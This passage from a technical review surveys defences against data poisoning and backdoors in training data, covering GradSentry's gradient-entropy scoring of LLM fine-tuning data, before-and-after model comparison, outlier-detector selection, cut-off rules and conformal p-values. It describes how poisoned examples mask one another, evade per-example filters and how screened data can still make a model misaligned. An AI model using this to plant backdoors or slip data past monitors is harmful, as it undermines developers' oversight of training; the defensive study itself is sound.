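In contrast to Souly and colleagues, Draganov and colleagues found that the share of poisoned examples mattered more than the number. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had as strong an effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. False alarms do more harm with an attack of this kind, because deleting clean examples raises the share of poison. If a filter ranks poison as more normal than clean data, as the neighbour distance did with spam text messages, deleting the examples it ranks as most anomalous could therefore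 strengthen the attack.

### Scoring what an example would teach

Another approach is to measure how an example would change the model, using its gradient, the set of parameter changes that would most quickly reduce the model's error on that example. Label-swap and TracIn use gradients to find wrong labels, and *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find backdoor poison in fine-tuning data.

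GradSentry looks at the gradient for the model's last layer, which turns its internal representation into scores for the next token. This gradient is a large table of numbers. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, splits the table into separate directions of change, each with a strength σ. The program keeps the 16 strongest directions and divides each strength by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆. The anomaly score is the normalised entropy of those shares:

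H = −(Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ) / ln 16

H is 0 when all the strength is in one direction, ln 4 / ln 16 = 0.5 when it is spread equally over four directions, and 1 when it is spread equally over all 16. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples usually had higher scores. Their explanation is that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, whereas from a poisoned one the model has to learn both the normal task and the response to the trigger.

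GradSentry's score for an example depends only on that example and the model, so poisoned examples can't mask one another in the ranking. One poisoned example can affect whether another is flagged only through the cut-off, which GradSentry chooses from the scores of the whole dataset.

The tests used Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, and four question-answering datasets with 3,401 or 5,000 training examples each, of which 10% were poisoned. Two of the methods tested, CUBE and GraCeFul, look for clusters of examples. CUBE uses the network's internal representations of the examples, and GraCeFul uses their gradients. The table gives averages over four attacks.

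| Dataset | CUBE: recall | CUBE: F1 | GraCeFul: recall | GraCeFul: F1 | GradSentry: recall | GradSentry: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 51.7% | 89.1% | 94.2% | 100% | 71.4% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 38.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| CoQA | 99.3% | 37.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.7% |
| NQ | 100% | 53.9% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 100% | 97.6% |

GradSentry found every poisoned example, but GraCeFul had the higher average F1 on all four datasets because it flagged fewer clean examples. Judging by GradSentry's figures, it removed about 270 clean examples from WebQA along with the 340 poisoned ones, while GraCeFul removed almost no clean examples and missed about 37 poisoned ones. The attack success rate on WebQA was zero after either filter, so the poisoned examples that GraCeFul missed did no measurable harm.

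GradSentry's advantage was clearer when the share of poisoned data varied. Its recall stayed at 100% for shares from 1% to 90%. When more than half of the data were poisoned, its F1 averaged 98.8%, while the F1 of both clustering methods fell to 50% or less. A clustering method has to label one group as poisoned, and the smaller group is the wrong choice when most of the data are poisoned.

Answer length may be a simpler explanation for the high scores. All four attacks added the same short message with a link to the end of the correct answer. The last layer's gradient is a sum with one term for each token the model is learning to predict, and each term contributes at most one direction. If training covers only the answer, a three-token answer can't score above ln 3 / ln 16 = 0.40, but the added message makes the answer longer and allows a higher score. If GradSentry is detecting long answers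 among short ones, it would work less well on data with long clean answers, or against poison that replaces one short answer with another.

Zhao and colleagues also tested poison written to evade their filter, and GradSentry still found all of it. But those examples also ended with the added message, so this test doesn't rule out the simpler explanation.

GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a model with 7 billion parameters. Checking 260 million documents would take two to five months on a single GPU, and probably more, since documents are longer than the questions and answers used in the tests. A large developer could do this. False alarms would be a bigger obstacle. Even at the 0.06% false-alarm rate it had on its best datasets, GradSentry would flag about 156,000 clean documents. Zhao and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and say that pretraining needs further work.

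### Cutting at the valley

GradSentry sets its cut-off without knowing how much of the data is poisoned. It draws a smooth curve showing how common each score is. If clean examples cluster around a low score and poisoned ones around a high score, the curve has two peaks. GradSentry puts the cut-off at the lowest point between the peak nearest 0 and the peak nearest 1.

When the curve has no clear pair of peaks, perhaps because the dataset is small or contains no poison, the program uses a fixed cut-off of 0.7. This can leave a clean dataset almost intact, unlike a rule that always removes the top 10%. On datasets with no poison, GradSentry kept 97.2% of the examples on average, compared with 79.4% for GraCeFul and 73.4% for CUBE. GradSentry's worst result was on WebQA, where it kept 89.4%.

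The best cut-off depends on the model. It was around 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral, but often around 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia. A default of 0.70 would probably flag many more clean examples than necessary for Vicuna and Pythia.

The valley can also be in the wrong place when the score ranks examples well. Zhao and colleagues computed the score from other layers of Llama-2-7B. For one component in the middle of the network, the best possible cut-off would have given an F1 of 95.4%, but the automatic rule gave 18.2%, with a recall of 100%. Flagging every example in a dataset with 10% poison would give the same two figures, since precision would be 10%. Using the last layer avoided this problem, but the team chose that layer using data in which they knew which examples were poisoned.

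A valley also appears only if there is enough poison to form a second peak. In the 5,000-example datasets, 1% poison is 50 examples, which can form a small peak if few clean examples score as high. With one poisoned document in a million, the scores of unusual clean documents would almost certainly hide the peak.

### Comparing the model before and after

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) look for poison that makes a fine-tuned model insert a particular name or sentence whenever it does a particular task. They compare the model with the same model before fine-tuning, rather than scoring the training data.

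One method for detecting poisoning tests a language model before and after fine-tuning on a list of 141 tasks and picks the three on which the two versions' predictions differ most. It then collects responses from both versions on those tasks and searches for wording that appears repeatedly after fine-tuning but never before. If such wording appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses to a task, the method classifies the model as poisoned.

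Sun and colleagues tested 216 poisoned models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 benign examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They report that the method worked across a range of settings, raised few false alarms on clean models, and detected stronger attacks more reliably. The method measures the combined effect of the poisoned examples, so it works whether they looked unusual or made one another look normal. But the user has to train the model first and include the affected task in the list, and a positive result doesn't identify which examples to delete.

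### When the effect depends on the other examples

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a screening monitor and still make a small research model misaligned, so that it behaves in harmful ways. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor when combined with clean, contrasting examples.

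A filter that scores examples one at a time can miss both kinds of data. With the first kind, the content of each example isn't suspicious enough for the monitor to reject it. With the second, the same examples can be nearly harmless in one training set and plant a backdoor in another, so no score based on the example alone can be right in both cases. GradSentry has this limitation too, because it computes each gradient on the model before fine-tuning, and so can't account for what the model will learn from the other examples. Isolation forests and neighbour distances do use the other examples, but only to measure how unusual each example is.

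Diluting poison with clean data, as the security agencies advise, has mixed effects. It made little difference to the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested and weakened the attack that Draganov and colleagues tested, but it can strengthen the kind of attack that Clarke and colleagues describe. A suspicious batch may therefore be unsafe to add to a larger dataset even if a small model trained on the batch alone shows no bad behaviour. A better test would be to train on the batch mixed with the data that the final model will use.

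## Choosing detector settings without labels

Several of the results above relied on settings that researchers chose using the true labels. Anderberg and colleagues used the k that gave each neighbour score its highest AUC, and GradSentry uses a network layer chosen on data with known poison. A defender with an unlabelled corpus can't choose settings this way, and the wrong k or subsample size can make a detector miss a whole group of poisoned examples.

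Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested whether a program could choose a detector and its settings without labels in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*. They ran 297 candidates on 39 datasets. Each candidate was one of eight detectors with particular settings, such as LOF with k = 20. The candidates included 81 isolation forests and 36 versions each of LOF and the neighbour distance. The team then used seven kinds of label-free criterion to pick a candidate for each dataset, and used the labels only to grade the picks.

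### Judging each detector by its own scores

One idea is that a good detector gives the bad examples clearly different scores from the rest. The Xie-Beni index splits the examples into a group with the highest scores and a group with all the others. With c₁ and c₀ as the average scores of the two groups and n as the number of examples,

XB = (Σ_high (s − c₁)² + Σ_rest (s − c₀)²) / (n(c₁ − c₀)²)

A low value means the scores form two compact, well-separated groups, but the index doesn't depend on which examples are in the high group. Ma and colleagues point out that a program assigning zeros and ones at random would look good. In the invented set of 1,020 examples, 20 of them bad, giving a score of 1 to 20 random examples and 0 to the rest produces an XB of 0, the best possible value, but an AUC of about 0.5. A real detector could get nearly the same XB by singling out 20 blank images.

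Detectors do better on two related criteria, excess mass and mass-volume, when they give most examples scores within a narrow range. Poisoned examples that mask one another get ordinary scores within that range, so missing them does not worsen a detector's result on either criterion.

IREOS uses the data to measure how easily a classifier can separate each example from all the others, and rates detectors higher if they give high scores to the easily separated examples. But an example in a tight group is hard to separate from the rest of the group, so IREOS has the same weakness as the detectors it evaluates. The user can allow for groups by setting a maximum group size, which was 10 in this study. IREOS was also slow, taking more than 16 days on the largest dataset, which had about 50,000 examples.

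### Judging detectors by agreement

Consensus criteria assume that good detectors resemble one another, while bad ones fail in different ways. Model centrality compares each candidate detector's ranking with all the others and picks the candidate with the highest average similarity. HITS, originally a method for ranking web pages, repeats a similar calculation, giving more weight to candidates that agree with other trusted candidates. ENS combines the rankings of selected candidates and picks the candidate closest to the combined ranking.

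Agreement is misleading when most candidates make the same mistake. One example uses the clean points 0 to 9, the outliers at 30 to 34, and four values of k for the k-th neighbour distance. Similarity in the table is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings.

| k | Average similarity to the other three | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
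| 5 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

Model centrality would choose k = 4 and rank k = 5 last, although k = 5 is the only setting that finds all the outliers. The other three values are too small for a group of five, so their results agree.

UDR, the remaining criterion, measures stability. Its inventors used it to choose settings for networks that learn to represent images, preferring those that gave similar results from different random seeds. Ma and colleagues adapted it to prefer detectors whose rankings change little between settings. They doubt that stability indicates a good detector, since even good detectors are often sensitive to their settings. A stable detector can also miss the same poison at every setting.

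### No better than an isolation forest

The table gives results averaged over the 39 datasets. Average precision is the precision at each bad example as a reviewer works down the ranking, averaged over all the bad examples. It depends more on the top of the ranking than AUC does.

| How the candidate was chosen | Average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Xie-Beni index | 0.354 | 0.690 |
| Excess mass | 0.322 | 0.682 |
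| IREOS | 0.335 | 0.730 |
| UDR | 0.384 | 0.769 |
| Model centrality | 0.404 | 0.771 |
| HITS | 0.397 | 0.762 |
| ENS | 0.371 | 0.749 |
| Any candidate at random | 0.342 | 0.704 |
| Isolation forest with random settings | 0.399 | 0.763 |

By average precision, the criteria that judged each detector alone did no better than a random choice. The consensus criteria beat a random choice, but none was significantly better than an isolation forest with random settings. By AUC, model centrality was significantly better than the forest, but the gain of 0.008 is too small to justify running 297 candidates.

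The published version, *The Need for Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), has the same results and conclusion. Its abstract describes the forest as having default settings, but the comparison still uses the average over all 81 forests.

The forest leaves a lot of room for improvement, since another type of detector had a higher average precision on 28 of the 39 datasets. The study is also of little use for understanding masking in isolation forests, because Ma and colleagues varied only the number of trees and the share of features available to each tree across the 81 versions, and not the subsample size ψ.

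### Learning from datasets that have labels

The main response to this result is meta-learning, which uses other datasets to choose the settings. Given 38 datasets with labelled anomalies, a program can measure which settings worked on them and use the results to choose settings for a 39th. An early version for anomaly detection was MetaOD, described in *Automatic Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (2021).

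*Hyperparameter Optimization for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (Zhao and Akoglu, 2022) introduced HPOD, a method that tunes one detector at a time. In advance, HPOD runs the detector with many settings on each labelled dataset and records the average precision. It then trains a model to predict average precision from the settings, general statistics about the dataset, and label-free criteria like those above. These criteria are too weak to choose the settings alone, but they can improve the prediction.

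For a new, unlabelled dataset, HPOD follows these steps:

1. Start with ten settings that worked well on the most similar labelled dataset.
2. Run the detector with each one and use the predictor to estimate its performance.
3. Fit a statistical model to these estimates. For any untried setting, it gives an expected performance μ and an uncertainty σ.
4. Try the setting with the largest expected improvement, then update the model.
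5. Repeat until time runs out, and choose the setting with the best predicted performance.

Expected improvement balances promising settings against unexplored ones. If b is the best prediction so far and u = (μ − b)/σ, then

EI = σ(uΦ(u) + φ(u))

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose b is 0.40. A setting with μ = 0.41 and σ = 0.01 has an expected improvement of 0.011, while one with μ = 0.38 and σ = 0.10 has 0.031. HPOD would try the second, because its uncertainty leaves more room for a large gain.

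On a dataset of foetal heart recordings, HPOD started with LOF at k = 23, which had an average precision of 0.287. After 30 rounds it had switched to k = 73 and a different distance measure, raising average precision to 0.357. The best of the 200 candidate settings had an average precision of 0.361.

Over 39 datasets, HPOD improved on the default settings by an average of 58% for LOF and 66% for the isolation forest. These percentages are gains in the chosen setting's rank among all the candidates, scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Moving from 0.50 to 0.79 would be a 58% gain, even if the average precision barely changed. For both detectors, default settings ranked last of all the methods compared, below random settings. The forest in Ma and colleagues' comparison may therefore have been harder to beat than one with default settings.

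### Old anomalies and new poison

Meta-learning works only if the new anomalies behave like the old ones. Few of the datasets in Ma and colleagues' collection resemble a poisoned corpus. Most have fewer than 100 features, and ten have more than 20% outliers, including SpamBase, where 40% of the emails are outliers. Only one of the 39 has less than 1% outliers, whereas all ten attacks in the main image–caption comparison poisoned 0.1% of the data or less.

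Zhao, Zhang and Akoglu (2022), in *Toward Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, explain how results from the wrong past datasets can lead to a poor choice of detector. Most of a dataset is clean, so its general statistics mainly describe the clean examples, and two datasets can look alike even if one has scattered outliers and the other has a tight cluster of them. Their method, ELECT, instead treats two datasets as similar if the same detectors are likely to do well on both.

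ELECT was tested on 30 datasets, made by separately adding three types of artificial outlier to ten datasets: global outliers far from all the data, local ones that are odd only compared with their neighbours, and clustered ones. ELECT's choices had an average rank of 55 among 297 candidates. Methods that compared datasets by their general statistics all had average ranks above 130, not much better than the 149 expected from a random choice.

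On the 39 ordinary datasets, ELECT was significantly better than an isolation forest, but its advantage over MetaOD, model centrality and HITS was not significant. These datasets include two versions of the medical dataset Pima, with the same number of examples, features and outliers. When a test leaves out one version, the other remains among the labelled datasets, so transfer looks easier than it would be for an unfamiliar corpus.

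In *Fast Unsupervised Deep Outlier Model Selection with Hypernetworks*, Ding, Zhao and Akoglu (2024) used results from MNIST's handwritten digits to choose settings for detectors based on neural networks. The chosen settings had a higher AUC than the average for random settings on all eight tasks with other digits, but a lower one on three of the five tasks with pictures of clothing. On one of those three, finding bags among trainers, their AUC was 0.903, compared with 0.946 for random settings.

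If digit images are a poor guide to choosing detector settings for clothing images, medical records and spam tables are probably a poor guide to choosing settings for finding backdoors in image embeddings. A collection of datasets with known poison would be more useful, particularly if it included several attacks and encoders.

### Starting from the expected type of anomaly

*We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2025) argues against looking for settings that work best on average over unrelated datasets. The researchers show that a trivial detector, which counts how many of an example's features are in the highest or lowest 5%, came second of five detectors on a standard benchmark that included recent neural-network methods. This detector can't find an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points.

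They propose grouping applications by properties such as the type of anomaly, its share of the data and how serious a false alarm would be, then choosing detectors and settings for each group. A defender who expects scattered wrong labels would use different settings from one who expects 250 similar documents.

Knowing the type of anomaly is not enough to choose a detector. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2024) cites an earlier comparison in which LOF worked best on local anomalies, but Röchner and colleagues report that its own results favoured the plain neighbour distance.

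Röchner and colleagues say that deliberately hidden anomalies can often be detected only within a local neighbourhood, and they recommend high precision because investigating false alarms takes substantial resources. Neither point applies well to tight groups of poison. Local density ratios compare each poisoned example mainly with others in its group, and missing a few hundred poisoned examples can be far worse than reviewing many clean ones. For poison, the group's likely size and share of the corpus are more useful starting points, since they determine which values of k and ψ can work.

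### Averaging over many settings

A defender who can't choose between settings can combine their scores. This takes little extra computation for the neighbour distance, because a single search for each example's 256 nearest neighbours also gives its score for every smaller k. Isolation forests with different subsample sizes need separate trees, but these are quick to build.

In the example with five outliers at 30 to 34, averaging each point's rank over k = 2 to 5 gives an AUC of 0.86, which is better than k = 2, 3 or 4 alone but worse than k = 5. Using each point's most anomalous rank instead gives 0.90. Averaging the distances gives 1.00, because the outliers' distances jump to at least 21 at k = 5, which outweighs their small distances at the other settings. Neighbour distances can't be averaged directly with isolation forest scores, because the two are on different scales.

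There is moderate evidence for averaging. Zhao and Akoglu compared HPOD with averaging the scores from randomly chosen settings. Averaging was not significantly worse for LOF (p = 0.061) and was barely significantly worse for the isolation forest (p = 0.048). In Ma and colleagues' study, HITS combined all 297 candidates into a ranking with an AUC of 0.785, compared with 0.763 for the forest. But Zhao, Zhang and Akoglu found that ELECT's single choice was significantly better than an average over all 297.

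Averaging scores across settings can't detect examples that every setting misses. If the data contains 250 similar poisoned examples and the values of k run from 5 to 100, the average will miss the group too. The range has to include settings suited to the largest group the defender is worried about, and enough of them to influence the average.

### Checking whether the ranking is stable

Running an isolation forest with several different seeds shows how much of its ranking is due to chance. If two runs share only half of their top 1,000 examples, the forest needs more trees before anyone deletes those examples. Changing the random batches tests a neighbour score in the same way.

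A stable ranking can still be wrong. In the example above, an isolation forest whose trees are each built on all fifteen points leaves two of the five outliers out of its top five, and with enough trees this happens whatever the seed. Adding trees makes the forest more consistent but doesn't reduce the masking. A neighbour search over the whole corpus uses no random numbers, so its ranking never changes between runs, even when it misses a cluster completely.

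Spam text messages show the same problem in real data. With all six embedding models in TAD-Bench, the neighbour distance ranked spam as more normal than genuine messages. A defender who compared those results would have been reassured by their consistency, even though the rankings were wrong.

Changes in scores between settings can be more informative. When k rises from 4 to 5, the scores of all five outliers jump from between 2 and 4 to at least 21. Examples whose scores jump together may form a group about as large as the k at which they jump, and a reviewer could check a few of them. The scores of small legitimate groups jump in the same way, so a jump is a reason to inspect the examples but not to delete them.

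### Planting known bad examples

A more direct test is to add some known bad examples to the corpus, run the detector and measure its recall on them. The defender can remove them afterwards. If the embeddings come from a model trained on the suspect data, the defender has to add the examples before training that model, since the detector may depend on the model having learned the backdoor.

Suppose the detector flags 95 of 100 planted examples. The measured recall is 95%, but another 100 examples of the same kind might give a different figure. The Wilson interval allows for this. For a measured share p out of n examples, the 95% confidence interval is

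(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

With p = 0.95 and n = 100, this gives a recall between 88.8% and 97.8%. If the corpus also contained 250 real poisoned examples of the same kind, we would expect the filter to miss between about 5 and 28 of them. Flagging 950 of 1,000 would narrow the interval to 93.5–96.2%.

This calculation treats each planted example as a separate trial. Members of a tight group tend to be caught or missed together, so 100 near-copies are closer to one trial than to 100. To test for masking, the defender should plant several unrelated groups, each of the size they fear, and count how many groups are caught. Catching 19 of 20 groups is also a 95% detection rate, but the interval is then 76% to 99%.

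Even a narrow interval accounts only for chance in which examples the defender planted, not for an attacker who uses a different kind of poison. In Huang and colleagues' tests with ViT-B/16, the isolation forest ranked the ordinary patch poison fairly well but did little better than guessing on the clean-label poison, even though both used a patch. A defender who planted only the ordinary kind would not have learned that the detector did poorly on the clean-label kind.

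Planted examples can also help choose k and ψ, but the defender then needs a second set to measure recall. If 50 settings each have a true recall of 90%, the best of them could easily catch 96 of the first 100 planted examples by luck. The same setting would probably catch around 90 of a fresh 100.

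## Choosing how many examples to flag

Suppose 250 of a million training examples are poisoned. Flagging the top 1% means flagging 10,000 examples, so at most 2.5% of the flagged examples can be poisoned, even if the detector ranks all 250 first.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector flags about 1,000 of the 999,750 clean examples. If it also catches 225 of the poisoned ones, fewer than one in five flagged examples is poisoned. A reviewer who spends a minute on each flagged example needs about 20 hours to check them all. For a pretraining corpus of 260 million documents, review at the same false-positive rate would take more than two years of full-time work.

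### Rules for setting the cut-off

| Rule | When it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed percentage | The user knows roughly how much of the data is bad | It removes as much from a clean dataset as from a poisoned one |
| Standard deviations above the mean | Clean scores follow a bell curve, and bad examples are rare | A long tail of clean scores causes false alarms, and numerous bad examples raise the cut-off |
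| Gap in the scores | Bad examples form a separate peak | Rare bad examples form no visible peak |
| Estimated contamination | The scores reveal the share of bad examples | An overestimate of one percentage point flags 10,000 extra examples in a million |
| Percentile of trusted scores | The trusted sample is clean and resembles the corpus | Unfamiliar but legitimate data look anomalous, and poison in the sample raises the cut-off |

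The 10% cut on the image–caption data stopped most of the backdoors, but nearly everything it deleted was clean.

A cut-off three standard deviations above the mean flags about 1,350 of a million clean examples if their scores follow a normal distribution, and about 18,300 if they follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail. The rule can also miss every poisoned example because of masking, which also affects Grubbs' test. If 10% of the data are poisoned and all have the same score, that score is always less than three standard deviations above the mean, however high it is.

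Quartiles are harder to distort. A common rule sets the threshold at the third quartile plus 1.5 times the distance between the first and third quartiles. In a million clean examples, this flags about 3,500 on the bell curve and 48,000 on the exponential one, which is too many to be useful for finding 250 bad ones.

GradSentry's rule of cutting at the valley between two peaks is also unlikely to work for so small a group.

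A cut-off at the 99th percentile of trusted scores flags about 1% of clean data, or 10,000 examples in a million. The choice of percentile hardly mattered when Paudice and colleagues screened spam, but it mattered more for LOF on handwritten digits. With 20% poison, the classifier's error rate was 39.1% without a filter, 7.9% with the cut-off at the 99th percentile and 15.5% at the 90th. The lower cut-off removes more clean digits as well as more poison, and losing the clean digits may have hurt the classifier more than removing the extra poison helped. Results varied a lot between random splits of the data, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

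### Estimating the share of bad examples

A user who knew the contamination could flag exactly that share of the examples. γGMM is a method for estimating it, introduced by Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2023), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*. It gives a range of possible shares with a probability for each, in four steps:

1. Score every example with several detectors and put the scores on a common scale. Each example becomes a point with one coordinate per detector.
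2. Describe these points as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. The program works out how many clusters it needs.
3. Sort the clusters from most to least anomalous, favouring those with high scores and little spread. Estimate the probability that each cluster is anomalous, given that all those before it are.
4. Combine these probabilities with the sizes of the clusters.

Suppose there are three clusters, containing 1%, 4% and 95% of the data. The first is anomalous with probability 99%. If it is, the second is anomalous with probability 30%, and the third is certainly normal. Ignoring uncertainty about the clusters' sizes, the contamination is 1% with probability 69%, 5% with probability 30%, and zero with probability 1%. The method would use the average, 2.2%, to set a cut-off, although the true contamination is almost certainly 1% or 5%. Perini and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the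 application to choose between such alternatives.

The user has to say how likely it is that the data contain no anomalies, and how likely it is that more than 15% are anomalous. Both probabilities default to 1%. The method also assumes that each cluster is entirely normal or entirely anomalous, and that anomalies make up at most 25% of the data.

Perini and colleagues tested γGMM on 22 datasets, two of them for detecting ice on wind-turbine blades, with ten detectors that included an isolation forest, the neighbour distance and LOF. Its estimates of the share of anomalies were off by 2.6 percentage points on average, compared with 3.3 and 3.6 for the best two of 21 other rules. The team then used the estimates to set cut-offs for the detectors that did best on each dataset. On average, F1 was about 12% lower than when the cut-offs were set from the true share, compared with 13% and 28% lower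 for the next best rules.

This accuracy is useful when 5% or 10% of the data are bad, but there is little reason to expect γGMM to measure shares below 0.1%. An error of 2.6 percentage points is about 100 times the share in the case of 250 poisoned examples in a million. The error might be smaller on data with few anomalies, but γGMM would still have to put the 250 poisoned examples in their own cluster, separate from unusual clean ones. If the poisoned examples mask one another in every detector, they fall into a normal cluster and the estimate leaves them out.

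γGMM is also poorly suited to checking whether a dataset is clean. The default settings give the most anomalous cluster a 99% chance of being truly anomalous, whatever the data look like.

### P-values from a trusted sample

A sample of clean examples can do more than supply a percentile. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use one to limit the share of false alarms among the flagged examples. For each suspect example, they count how many of n trusted examples look at least as anomalous:

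p = (1 + number of trusted examples with an equal or higher score) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 trusted examples score at least as high as the suspect one, the suspect example's p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. A clean example from the same source as the trusted ones is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 0.5% chance of a p-value this low.

A cut-off of 0.005 would still flag about 5,000 clean examples in a million. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged examples that are clean. For m suspect examples and a target rate α:

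1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m.
3. Flag the k examples with the smallest p-values.

If the cut-off is t, about mt clean examples will fall below it by chance. They make up about mt/k of a list of k flagged examples, and this share is at most α if t is at most αk/m.

To flag 250 examples in a million with α = 10%, their p-values must be no higher than 0.1 × 250/1,000,000 = 0.000025. With n trusted examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so about 40,000 trusted examples are needed, even if every poisoned example outscores all of them. If only 125 poisoned examples do, flagging those 125 requires about 80,000.

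The procedure flags either nothing or at least m/((n + 1)α) examples, a general limit given by Deng and Fu (2026) in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*. With 1,000 trusted examples and the same target, it would have to flag nearly 10,000 examples or none, so even a perfect ranking of the 250 poisoned examples would usually result in no flags.

One way round the limit is to replace each p-value with a random number between it and the next lower step. Deng and Fu prove that this keeps the false discovery rate under control and can allow some flags where there would otherwise be none. But with 1,000 trusted examples, about 1,000 clean examples and the 250 poisoned ones would all score higher than every trusted example, and the random numbers can't separate the clean from the poisoned. Deng and Fu also show that giving the smaller random numbers to the examples with higher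 scores can break the guarantee.

A larger α needs fewer trusted examples. At α = 90%, about 4,400 are enough to allow 250 flags. A list that contains all 250 poisoned examples and is 90% clean has 2,500 entries, which take 42 hours to review. Spending that time may be worthwhile if collecting trusted data is expensive.

### How far the guarantee goes

The false discovery rate is an average over all the trusted samples the user might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates why this matters with the case where the trusted examples happen to have unusually low scores, which tends to make the p-values of all the suspect examples too small at once.

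With 40,000 trusted examples and a perfect ranking, an average of about 25 clean examples would score higher than every trusted example. They would make up 9% of a list of 275. But that number can vary, because the cut-off depends only on the highest trusted score. A formula that Bates and colleagues use for the false-positive rate gives a one in ten chance that the list would include at least 58 clean examples, or 19% of its entries.

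Bates and colleagues also offer stricter p-values that hold for a chosen share of possible trusted sets, such as 90%. One version raises the smallest possible p-value from about 1/n to 4.6/n, so reaching 0.000025 would take about 184,000 trusted examples.

The proofs assume that clean examples are independent. But scraped data contain many near-copies, such as the 798 pictures of a birthday cake, and these tend to fall on the same side of the cut-off. Removing duplicates first should help.

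The trusted examples also have to go through the same process as the suspect ones. If the embeddings come from a model trained on the suspect data, that model may represent its own training examples differently from new ones, so clean examples in the corpus could score higher or lower than trusted examples for reasons unrelated to poison. As with planted examples, the user can avoid this by adding the trusted examples to the corpus before training the model.

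### When the trusted sample isn't clean

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, tested what happens when the trusted sample contains outliers. In six experiments, the normal images came from CIFAR-10 and the outliers from other image collections. The table shows average results with the cut-off set for a 1% false-positive rate. Detection is measured relative to using the sample unchanged.

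| Treatment of the trusted sample | False positives, 1% outliers | False positives, 5% outliers | Detection, 1% outliers | Detection, 5% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used as it was | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All outliers removed | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.17 | 1.96 |
| Highest scores removed unchecked | 1.7% | 3.6% | 1.66 | 4.16 |
| 50 highest scores checked by hand | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.17 | 1.79 |

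Outliers in the trusted sample mostly made the test flag too few examples. They had high scores, so they raised the p-values of similar outliers in the suspect data. When 5% of the trusted sample were outliers, the test found only about half as many outliers in the suspect data as it would have with a clean sample.

Deleting the highest-scoring trusted examples without checking them also removed unusual clean ones. This lowered the cut-off too far and raised the false-positive rate to as much as 3.6 times the target. Checking 50 examples by hand and removing only the real outliers worked much better. Checking 50 random examples and keeping only the clean ones was useless at this target, because the smallest possible p-value with 50 examples is about 2%.

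Bashari and colleagues warn that outliers with low scores can instead increase false alarms, but their formula implies that the increase is small. If 5% of the trusted sample consists of outliers that all score low, the false-positive rate rises only from 1% to about 1.05%.

Contamination of the trusted sample matters far more when poison is rare. If one of the 40,000 trusted examples is poisoned and belongs to the same group as the 250 poisoned examples in the corpus, it will probably outscore some of them, leaving fewer than 250 with a p-value of 0.000025. The procedure will then almost always flag nothing. A random sample of 40,000 from the corpus would contain ten poisoned examples on average, so the trusted sample has to come from somewhere the attacker couldn't reach. Checking it by hand isn't enough if the poison looks normal to a reader.

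A trusted sample can also be clean but unlike the corpus. If it comes from encyclopaedia articles and the corpus also includes forum posts, the posts may score higher than every trusted example. They would be statistical outliers because they come from a different source, but filling the list with them would not help find poison. A trusted sample needs the same mix of sources as the corpus, which is difficult to arrange for data scraped from the whole web.

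### SelfClean's automatic cut-off

SelfClean is a program for auditing image datasets, described by Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*. It looks for off-topic images, near-duplicates and wrong labels, and needs no trusted sample. It trains a network on the dataset without using the labels, then scores the images by distances between their embeddings. For wrong labels, the score is

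b² / (a² + b²)

where a is the distance to the nearest image with the same label and b the distance to the nearest with a different label. Low scores are suspicious.

In the earlier example, with bridges at 0 to 9 and piers at 40 to 49, suppose the bridge at 5 is labelled "pier". Its nearest "pier" is 35 units away and its nearest "bridge" is 1 unit away, so its score is 1/1,226, or 0.0008. The pier at 44 scores 0.9992. But if a second bridge, at 5.1, were also mislabelled, the one at 5 would have a "pier" only 0.1 units away, and its score would rise to 0.99. Two similar errors can mask each other because the score uses only the nearest neighbour of each label.

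To set the cut-off, SelfClean first replaces each score s with ln(s/(1 − s)), which stretches out the values near zero. The single mislabelled bridge moves to −7.1, while a score of 0.5 becomes 0. It then fits a smooth curve to the low end of the scores and flags images whose scores are lower than the curve makes plausible. The user supplies a significance level and a rough guess of the contamination rate, but the guess doesn't fix how many images the program flags. Gröger and colleagues guessed 10% and found problems in less than 1% of ImageNet and several medical datasets, but near-duplicates in about 15% of Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs.

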